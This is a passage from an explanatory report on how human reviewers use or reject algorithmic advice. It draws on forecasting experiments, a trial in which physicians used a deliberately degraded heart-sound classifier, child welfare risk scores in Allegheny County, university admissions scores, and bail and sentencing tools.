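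Some loss of enthusiasm was justified, because people had expected far too much. In the largest experiment, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6. They also expected to get 17 right themselves, and people got about 2. Participants who had seen both perform expected about 16 from the model and 9 from themselves. These estimates were about half the control group's and still put the model well ahead, yet most of these participants bet on themselves. They did underestimate the model's lead in average error, putting it at 1.8 ranks when it was about 4, but even a lead of 1.8 was a reason to choose the model.

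Few of these participants are likely to have been professional forecasters. They were visitors to a university laboratory, aged 21 to 24 on average, and online workers. Dietvorst and colleagues cite one earlier experiment on expertise, by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula's forecasts and did worse as a result.

The choice also differed from a reviewer's work in that participants had to commit to one forecaster in advance, whereas a reviewer sees the machine's answer on each file and can accept or reject it.

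### Does a human advisor's error do the same damage?

*Replication report resources*, a set of course notes, lists only one published replication of the airline experiment, by Jung and Seiter (2021), which found an effect of similar size. But people in that experiment choose between the model and themselves, so they may be forgiving their own mistakes. The experiment with a stranger partly addresses this worry, because seeing the model err made people less likely to choose it there too. It was also the only experiment in which seeing the human's errors significantly lowered people's confidence in the human, so people do hold errors against other people, though less than against a model.

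Other researchers have compared machine and human advisors, as the strict definition of algorithm aversion requires. In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, people did not generally use human advice more than automated advice, but after bad advice they cut their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice. *Watch Me Improve* (2021) found no difference in reliance on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisors, but did find one once people were familiar with the advisors and had seen them err. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, studied successive forecasts after bad advice from an otherwise good advisor, and their results did not confirm algorithm aversion. They had only 87 participants, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

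*Watch Me Improve* also suggests why people forgive humans more easily. When an advisor showed that it could learn, the effect of familiarity disappeared. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this will expect a machine to keep making an error that a colleague would learn to avoid.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

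Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its answers. In most of the experiments, participants predicted how high-school students had ranked on a math test and read that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points.

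The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a later experiment, 71% of people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 points, 71% when the limit was 5 points and 68% when it was 2. When they could not adjust the forecasts, 47% chose it.

In these experiments, people chose before they had seen the model perform. In a final experiment, some participants had to use the model's answers for ten forecasts while others could adjust them, and everyone then learned their average error. When they picked a method for ten more forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the answers chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Having some control seems to make people both more willing to try a model and more tolerant of its errors.

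Reviewers who keep the final decision have more control than this. They resemble a group in the first experiment who saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked. That group's forecasts differed from the model's by about 8 points on average, compared with about 19 points for people who forecast without seeing the model's. The outright refusals in the 2015 experiments may therefore overstate how often a reviewer would ignore advice that is already in front of her.

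A tight limit on adjustments would also remove the protection a human reviewer is supposed to provide. If a forecast is 40 points off, moving it by 2 leaves an error of at least 38. The limits did little harm in these experiments because participants couldn't tell which forecasts were badly off, and their adjustments often made forecasts worse. In the final experiment, people who chose to adjust by up to 10 points had an average error of 17.9, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust freely. But professionals sometimes have information that a model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues in which experts at supply-chain companies improved an algorithm's forecasts when they made large adjustments, but not small ones.

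### Which errors come to light

In the experiments with feedback, the researchers told people the right answers or how far off they had been. At work, a reviewer discovers an error only by recognizing it in the file or learning the outcome later.

Which outcomes a reviewer sees often depends on her own decisions. A college learns how its admitted students do, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. In a hypothetical example, a model recommends 100 applicants, 80 of whom would do well. The admissions officer admits 60 and rejects 40. Of the 60 she admits, 54 do well. Of the 40 she rejects, 26 would have done well, so 65% of her rejections were mistakes. She sees only that 90% of the students she admitted succeeded.

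This is the *selective-feedback problem*. A person who rejects advice doesn't learn whether it was right, so the good advice she rejects can't restore her trust. The officer in the example will learn about the model's 6 bad recommendations she followed but not the 26 good ones she turned down. If those 6 failures lead her to reject more applicants next year, she will have even less evidence that could change her mind.

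A radiologist finds out about a machine's false alarms more readily than its misses, which can make her trust it too much. If the software marks a harmless spot and she orders a biopsy, the biopsy exposes the false alarm. If the software misses a tumor and she passes the scan as clear, nobody does a biopsy, and the error may surface years later at another hospital. She may come to doubt the software's marks while remaining confident about the areas it leaves unmarked.

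Errors that a reviewer could recognize in the file may be too rare to teach her much. As before, let $q$ be the machine's error rate and $d$ the share of its errors that the reviewer would recognize. Over $n$ files, she recognizes $nqd$ errors on average, and the chance that she recognizes none is

$$(1 - qd)^n$$

At a 1% error rate, 200 files contain two errors on average, and a reviewer who recognizes half of all errors sees one on average. She has a 37% chance of seeing none. If the machine's error rate doubles to 2%, she sees two on average but still has a 13% chance of seeing none. She would need about 1,800 files to tell the two rates apart, if she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the change.

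Half is not too low a guess for the share of the machine's errors that reviewers recognize. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites mammography research by Alberdi and colleagues as finding that experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

Skilled reviewers notice more of the machine's errors. If the machine makes two errors in 200 files, a reviewer who recognizes 80% of errors will see 1.6 of them on average, while a novice who recognizes 20% will see 0.4. The machine will therefore look four times as unreliable to the skilled reviewer. This could be one reason why experienced reviewers in some studies rely less on machines. To that extent their caution is justified, because their estimate of the error rate is closer to the truth than a novice's.

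But a reviewer may also count errors that the machine didn't make. Suppose she is right on 95% of files and the machine on 99%, and their errors are independent. In 200 yes-or-no files, they will disagree about 12 times, and she will be wrong in about 10 of those cases. If she never learns the outcomes and assumes the machine is wrong whenever they disagree, she will think it is wrong 6% of the time.

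### A machine that failed while physicians used it

Errors were common in the heart-sound trial that Bihorac summarized. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The physicians read that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. But the researchers had edited its advice to be correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the physicians saw the advice before hearing each recording. The others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

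The physicians' accuracy with the advice fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The unaided accuracy of the physicians who answered before seeing the advice didn't change significantly, so the recordings hadn't become harder. Physicians with the advice were less accurate than the machine in the first block. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the machine but less accurate than unaided physicians. The advice in the last block was always wrong, so a physician who recognized this could have classified every recording correctly by reversing it.

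Few of them noticed that the system had become less reliable. Afterward, only six people (12.5%) mentioned it unprompted, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

The procedure didn't tell the physicians whether their answers were right, so they had to infer the decline from their disagreements with the machine, which should have been frequent. A physician who is right 80% of the time, independently of the machine, would disagree with it on two or three recordings in the first block, four or five in the second, five in the third and eight in the last.

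Many physicians seem to have blamed themselves. Among those who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers fell from block to block, although their accuracy didn't. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the machine. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported accuracy of 96% made physicians question their own judgment. That would have been reasonable after the first few disagreements, because by the formula given earlier, a machine that is right 96% of the time has an 86% chance of being right when it disagrees with a physician who is right 80% of the time. But after eight disagreements in ten recordings, the physician should have begun to doubt the 96% figure.

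The trial provides little evidence about the effect of long experience. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced physicians. The results were the same after the researchers adjusted for years of work and self-rated skill, but a group of 11 is too small to rule out a benefit of experience. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction. This makes the physicians' failure to notice more striking, but it also means that wrong advice may not be the only cause of the last drop in accuracy.

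### Judging before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means arranging a task so that people must think about a case before they can accept advice on it, for example by requiring them to answer first. Schlicker and colleagues expected this requirement to help physicians override wrong advice, but it did not improve their accuracy overall. In the last block, physicians who answered first got 52% right, and those who saw the advice first got 65% right. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 27 percentage points for that gap, so the trial doesn't establish that answering first lowers accuracy.

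Schlicker and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), which reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the heart-sound trial, because cognitive forcing takes several forms. De Jong and colleagues, for instance, used partial explanations of the advice, and their success with those doesn't show that recording a first answer works.

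Having reviewers give their own answer before they see the machine's can correct inattention, but not a presumption that the machine knows better. Physicians in every group of the trial had to listen to a short recording, so inattention was probably not the main problem. The causal-inference analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment also often gave up positions they had already taken.

Committing to a first answer could also make people more stubborn in general, as it may have done with the graders in Ghana. It would then reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, and researchers who tested it only with wrong advice would miss the increase.

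Whether or not first answers help the physicians who give them, they let a hospital count how often its physicians disagree with a machine. A rise from about three disagreements in ten to eight in ten would stand out in a log, even if nobody knew the right answers. Schlicker and colleagues make the related point that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor many cases at once.

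### Whom reviewers blame for a disagreement

The forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' study abandoned a good model after watching it err, while many of the physicians kept deferring to a machine that had become useless. The studies differ in their tasks and participants, but the most important difference is probably the feedback participants received. The forecasters saw the right answer beside the model's, so they knew the model was wrong. The physicians saw only that the machine disagreed with them, which didn't show who was wrong.

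When no outcome shows who was right in a disagreement, the reviewer judges by what she already believes. If she trusts herself more than the machine, she will count most disagreements as its errors and grow averse to it, even when most of the errors are hers. If she has read that the machine is 96% accurate, she will count them as her own errors and defer more. Other evidence in the file can correct either reaction. For example, child welfare screeners who were shown faulty risk scores could compare each score with the details of the report.

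Feedback doesn't expose every kind of error. A forecaster can't miss the error when a model predicts the 80th percentile for a student who finished at the 30th. But the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study kept believing in a worthless classification, and no single patient could contradict it because the error was in a claim about recovery rates. A physician has to compare groups of patients to discover such an error.

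*Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* argues that clear, repeated feedback can also teach people how good they are themselves, which should reduce any aversion that comes from overconfidence. Long experience doesn't guarantee such feedback. A reviewer may work for twenty years and learn the outcomes of only those cases that she or the machine flagged. To judge how far to trust herself or the machine, she needs outcomes for cases chosen regardless of what either decided. A radiologist, for example, could have a panel reread randomly chosen scans, including some that both she and the software had passed as clear.

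## What reviewers do with advice inside working institutions

Most of the experiments described so far gave a reviewer a short task and nobody to consult. At work, she has a full file, colleagues and rules, and she may have to answer for the outcome. Studies inside working institutions include all of these conditions, but usually nobody knows the right answer to each case.

### Admissions officers and two interchangeable scores

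In the 2021–22 admissions cycle, a highly selective US university no longer required standardized test scores. To help its officers decide which files to read first, it showed them an algorithmic score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The score was the applicant's decile for predicted chance of admission, with 10 the highest. Officers kept full discretion, and no stage had a cutoff score.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two versions of the model behind the score, one trained on the previous year's admissions decisions and the other on the previous two years'. The two were about equally accurate but gave different deciles to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which version's score the officers would see, so they could vary the advice without knowingly giving anyone a worse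 score.

The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants, by about two deciles on average. Showing officers the higher score raised these applicants' chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1). Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of score had little influence, and that their data rule out effects much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one percentage point would raise their chances by a quarter.

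Lee and colleagues also checked whether the effect grew with the gap between the two scores, and saw no consistent pattern. However, their breakdown by gap reverses the sign of each difference in cases where the first model gave the higher score, as the admission rates printed beside the differences show. The table below uses those rates to combine these cases with those where the second model gave the higher score.

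| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decile | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 2 deciles | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 3 deciles | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 4 to 6 deciles | 1,782 | 2.8% | 3.5% |

Among applicants whose two scores differed by two to six deciles, the university admitted about 4.2% when the higher score was displayed and 3.1% when the lower one was, a difference of 1.1 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 1.9). This is weak evidence of influence, because the gaps were grouped after the fact and the effect disappears at the largest gaps, where it should be strongest. Still, the scores may have had a modest influence that the overall average hides.

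Even if the officers really were insensitive to the score, sound judgment is one of several possible reasons. The models used grades, essays and activities, which the officers could read for themselves, and had no access to the recommendation letters. An officer who has read the whole file learns little from a summary of part of it, so under the best-weight formula for correlated errors she should give the summary little weight.

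Aversion would produce the same result, because officers who distrusted any machine's opinion of an applicant would also have ignored the score. The experiment can't test for aversion, because no officers saw the score attributed to a colleague. There was also no group without a score, so the experiment doesn't show whether having a score changed anything.

The officers may also have believed the university when it said the score was only a rough guide to where to focus. Lee and colleagues add that officers could have given the score real weight while treating a 6 and a 7 as much the same. If the way the university presented the score explains the result, the same officers might follow the score closely at a university that used it as a cutoff. Whatever the explanation, the result can't count as appropriate reliance, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer.

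### Child welfare screeners and a faulty score

Screeners at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model computed from public records. If the model scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or higher, the software flagged the case for "mandatory" investigation. A screener could still close a flagged case, but only with a supervisor's approval.

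The county later discovered that a fault had set some of the model's inputs to zero, so screeners had seen some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions through 2017. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases with the flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have had the flag at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

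These results suggest that the screeners avoided many omission errors. The results are less reassuring about commission errors, because screeners still investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged cases. Nobody knows how many of these they would have investigated without the flag, so the 57% is not a rate of overreliance.

The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. De-Arteaga and colleagues computed them later, after some of the records had changed, for example because the county had named a different person as the suspected perpetrator. If an investigation added to a family's record, it would raise the recalculated scores of families that screeners had chosen to investigate and make the screeners look more perceptive than they were. The researchers think such changes mattered less than the fault. Investigators' findings also support the screeners' choices. Among investigated families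 with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The screeners did better than the physicians in the heart-sound trial, most of whom kept deferring to a failing machine. One likely reason is that the screeners had information the fault couldn't affect. They knew what the caller had reported, and they could open the original records that the model had misread. A screener who saw a long history of neglect in those records could override a low score without suspecting a software fault.

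De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and they leave open whether people hired later would do as well. If later hires did worse, the protection would come from having practiced the work unaided, and it would weaken as the original screeners retired.

### A racial gap between screeners and their tool

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the Allegheny screeners' decisions with what the tool would have decided alone. If the county had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The screeners, who could see the tool's scores, produced a gap of 9 points.

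The county then sent the researchers better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the analysis:

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
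| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result held, but the first row changes its meaning by showing that the screeners' gap was almost as small before they had the tool as afterward. They seem to have kept to roughly their old rates, and the larger gap comes from a policy the county never adopted. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found that once screeners could see scores, they investigated more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones.

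A smaller gap doesn't show that the screeners' decisions were more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the screeners (51.0% to 46.5%), but with the better data the screeners were slightly ahead (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also object to the measure, because it scores screeners on predicting outcomes that the tool's designers chose and that the screeners were not trying to predict.

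*Better Together?*, a randomized trial by Grimon and Mills (2025) with a sample size of 4,681, measured harm to children more directly. In another US county, teams of about five child protection workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could consult a score that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Consulting the score was voluntary, and teams did so in at least 73% of the decisions where they could.

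Access to the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injury by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families than before. Investigations shifted toward children who were more likely to come to harm, but not because the teams deferred to the score, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them some work in reviewing a family's history, so that they could discuss what had changed since. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score automatically would have produced worse results.

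In this trial, the advice was useful because it drew attention to information that the score left out. Researchers who counted only how often the teams followed high scores might have missed this and concluded that the teams were ignoring good advice. The trial had no planted errors, so it can't show whether the teams would have caught a faulty score.

### Judges with aims of their own

Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for a recommendation to avoid jail. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges,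 but they followed it for fewer than half of the offenders who received it.

Judges often departed from the scores for young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young people get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate from simulations that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may accept that he is likely to reoffend but still consider his youth a reason for leniency, which the score doesn't measure. Her decision is then neither algorithm aversion nor a mistake about risk.

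Even so, the reform didn't achieve its purpose. Judges locked up about as many nonviolent offenders as before, Stevenson and Doleac found no robust fall in reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The scores also explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, which limited how much judges could have gained by following them.

Two randomized trials tested a newer tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which judges use shortly after an arrest to decide whether to release a defendant or require cash bail. It combines age and criminal history into risk scores, and a local formula turns those scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where clerks gave the judge the assessment only in even-numbered cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin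 and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in four Utah counties. The Dane County percentages below come from a later analysis of that county's trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| What the judge had besides the tool | Police affidavit and a hearing, often with details from the lawyers | Paper file only, with no hearing |
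| Judge required cash bail against the recommendation | 9.4% without the tool, 7.4% with it | 52.7% without, 46.1% with |
| Judge released against the recommendation | 20.7% without, 17.1% with | 5.0% without, 5.6% with |
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% without, 75.5% with | 42.3% without, 48.3% with |

The Dane County judge was mostly more lenient than the tool and the Utah judges were much harsher, but in both places seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 6 percentage points. The agreement rate alone would have been a misleading measure of reliance, because the Dane County judge agreed with the tool in about three-quarters of cases but would have agreed in 70% without seeing it.

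The overall release rate in Dane County barely reflects this influence. The judge released 705 of 943 defendants without cash bail when the tool was absent and 705 of 948 when it was present. The tool made the judge more lenient in some cases and stricter in others, but these changes canceled out and didn't make the decisions more accurate. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. The judge therefore had good reason to override it often, though Grimon and Mills note that the trial covered only one judge.

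Bail judges have used their discretion much less well than child protection teams. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than chance. Some of the difference may come from the work itself, since the child protection teams discussed each family and had the caller's account, while bail judges often decide within minutes. But the other 10% of judges did at least as well as the algorithm, so the same job and the same tool can produce both good and bad overrides.

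### Following the advice that fits

A reviewer may follow a machine mainly when its advice matches what she already believes, which researchers call *selective adherence*. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three survey experiments in the Netherlands with 605 to 1,345 participants. Participants did not follow the algorithm blindly when other evidence contradicted it. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it fit an ethnic stereotype, and this tendency did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert.

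In the third experiment, which tested civil servants, the stereotype had no such effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that wrongly flagged families, many with immigrant backgrounds, for suspected benefit fraud.

Friso Selten and colleagues (2023) found selective adherence among Dutch police officers who used a mock system for planning police work. The officers followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment, and explanations of the recommendations made no difference.

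A reviewer can reasonably put more trust in advice she already agrees with. If she is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and a machine in 90%, and their errors are independent, they are both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%. When they agree, the shared answer is right about 97% of the time. But this reasoning holds only if she reached her judgment by reading the file. If she started from a stereotype, her agreement with the machine adds no evidence about the person whose case she is reviewing.

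Selective adherence can look like aversion in one case and deference in the next. Suppose that a tool recommends release for 60 of 100 defendants in each of two groups, and detention for the other 40. A judge who thinks the second group more dangerous responds as follows:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommendations she follows | 54 of 60 (90%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Detention recommendations she follows | 24 of 40 (60%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
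| Defendants she releases | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

A researcher who studied only the release recommendations for the second group would see the reviewer reject 40% of them and might conclude that she is averse to the tool. She would seem deferential if the researcher looked only at the detention recommendations for that group. Across both groups, she follows an average of 75% of each kind of recommendation and seems to have no particular leaning. Yet she releases 30 more people from the first group than from the second, although the tool treated the groups alike.

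The Intercept (2020) reports a 2019 study which found that Kentucky bail judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black than when he was white. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who cite the study as Alex Albright's, explain that the racial gap widened because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more and because judges overrode lenient scores more often for Black defendants. The difference between counties could widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

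In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide effect of the sentencing tool on racial disparities. But disparities grew in the courts that seemed to respond most to the scores, partly because judges there sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues did not find that screeners widened existing racial gaps by following their tool more readily for one race than another.

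### Defaults, blame and the cost of overriding

These institutions differed in what happened if the reviewer did nothing unusual, and in what it cost her to disagree:

| Setting | Default | Cost of overriding | Other information | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University admissions | None | None | Essays, letters, school records | Professional norms that support discretion |
| Allegheny County hotline | Investigate flagged cases | Supervisor's approval | The call and the original records | A supervisor reviews the override |
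| Child protection teams | None | None | The call, records, team discussion | The team decides together |
| Virginia sentencing | Avoid jail below a cutoff score | No meaningful penalty | The full criminal case | Judges fear blame if someone they release reoffends |
| Kentucky bail, after June 2011 | No money bail for low or moderate risk | No penalty | Details of the alleged offense | The recommendation can share the blame |

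The settings differ in too many ways for a simple comparison to show which feature matters. Allegheny screeners had to ask permission to close flagged cases and still closed about a third of them, while Virginia's judges could freely depart from recommendations and did so more than half the time. But the flag marked the clearest cases, and the recommendations concerned people already guilty of a felony. Outside information doesn't explain every override either, since Utah's judges had only a paper file and disagreed with their tool far more than the Dane County judge, who had a hearing.

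Kentucky provides the best evidence on defaults because it added a recommendation without changing the risk score. Judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy recommended against requiring money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk ones before and after the change. The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had apparently done in only about 80% of cases before. After accounting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

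Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors. Judges can see that such defendants are low-risk without a score, so they can't have learned much about them from the recommendation. Albright argues that the recommendation made judges more lenient by reducing their liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it.

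A simple model shows how blame can cause overreliance even in a reviewer who doesn't trust the machine. Suppose she thinks the advice is wrong with probability $p$. If she follows it and it is wrong, she suffers blame $b_f$. If she overrides it and it was right, she suffers blame $b_o$. Overriding also costs her $c$ in time and paperwork. It is in her interest to override only when $p\,b_f > (1-p)\,b_o + c$, which gives

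$$p > \frac{b_o + c}{b_f + b_o}$$

If both errors bring equal blame and overriding is free, she should override whenever she thinks the advice is more likely wrong than right. Now suppose that overriding good advice brings 10 units of blame, following bad advice brings only 5, and getting permission costs 1. Her threshold rises to 11/15, or 73%, so she will follow advice that she believes has a 70% chance of being wrong. Training her to spot the machine's errors won't help in such a case, because she has already spotted the error. (The numbers are invented.)

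The same pressure can also reduce underreliance. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than jailing someone who would not have. A low risk score may give judges political cover to be lenient. The state's separate tool for sex offenders allowed longer sentences for those at high risk and no reductions for the rest, yet sentences fell overall after judges began using it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest political cover as one possible reason.

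The effect of a default can also fade. Nobody supervised how Kentucky's judges used the scores. According to The Intercept, Megan Stevenson found that the judges gradually returned to their earlier habits, and that more than half of the policy's initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016.

An institution can also avoid making either the human's or the AI's answer the default. Lee and colleagues describe a new process at Virginia Tech in which a human reader and an AI system both score applicants' essays. If their scores differ enough, the essay goes to another person. The first reader then has no reason to copy the AI's score to avoid asking permission to depart from it.

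None of these field studies compared senior reviewers with junior ones in the same job, so they provide only indirect evidence about the value of experience. In Allegheny County, experience probably helped because the screeners could read the original records and had the authority to act on them. An equally skilled screener who saw only the score, or who expected trouble for every override, would have had less chance to use her skill.

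### Scores that made no argument

Most of these tools were simple, and several are old. Virginia's sentencing scores date from the early 2000s. The Minneapolis Fed reproduces the version of Kentucky's tool that judges used from March 2011 to July 2013. It was a list of yes-or-no questions, each worth a few points, and a clerk could have added up the score by hand. The Dane County trial ran from 2017 to 2019 and used a formula based on eight criminal-history factors and age. The admissions models of 2022 used a more complex method but gave the officers only a number from 1 to 10.

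Language models can give a reviewer reasons for a recommendation and answer her objections. The analysts in the farming study mostly adopted whichever option an AI agent had argued for, whereas the evaluators in Ghana, who saw GPT-4's grades, mostly kept their own. The two studies differ in many other ways, but they suggest that an argument may sway professionals who would disregard a number.

Adding an argument to the score could also weaken the protection that the Allegheny screeners had. Their tool displayed only a score, so they had to look at the call and the records to learn about the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have noticed the false zeros if the tool had displayed its inputs. But screeners might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records. A system that writes a fluent account of a family's history makes both outcomes more likely,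 because the account contains more claims that a careful screener can check, but its fluency gives screeners who are busy less reason to do so.
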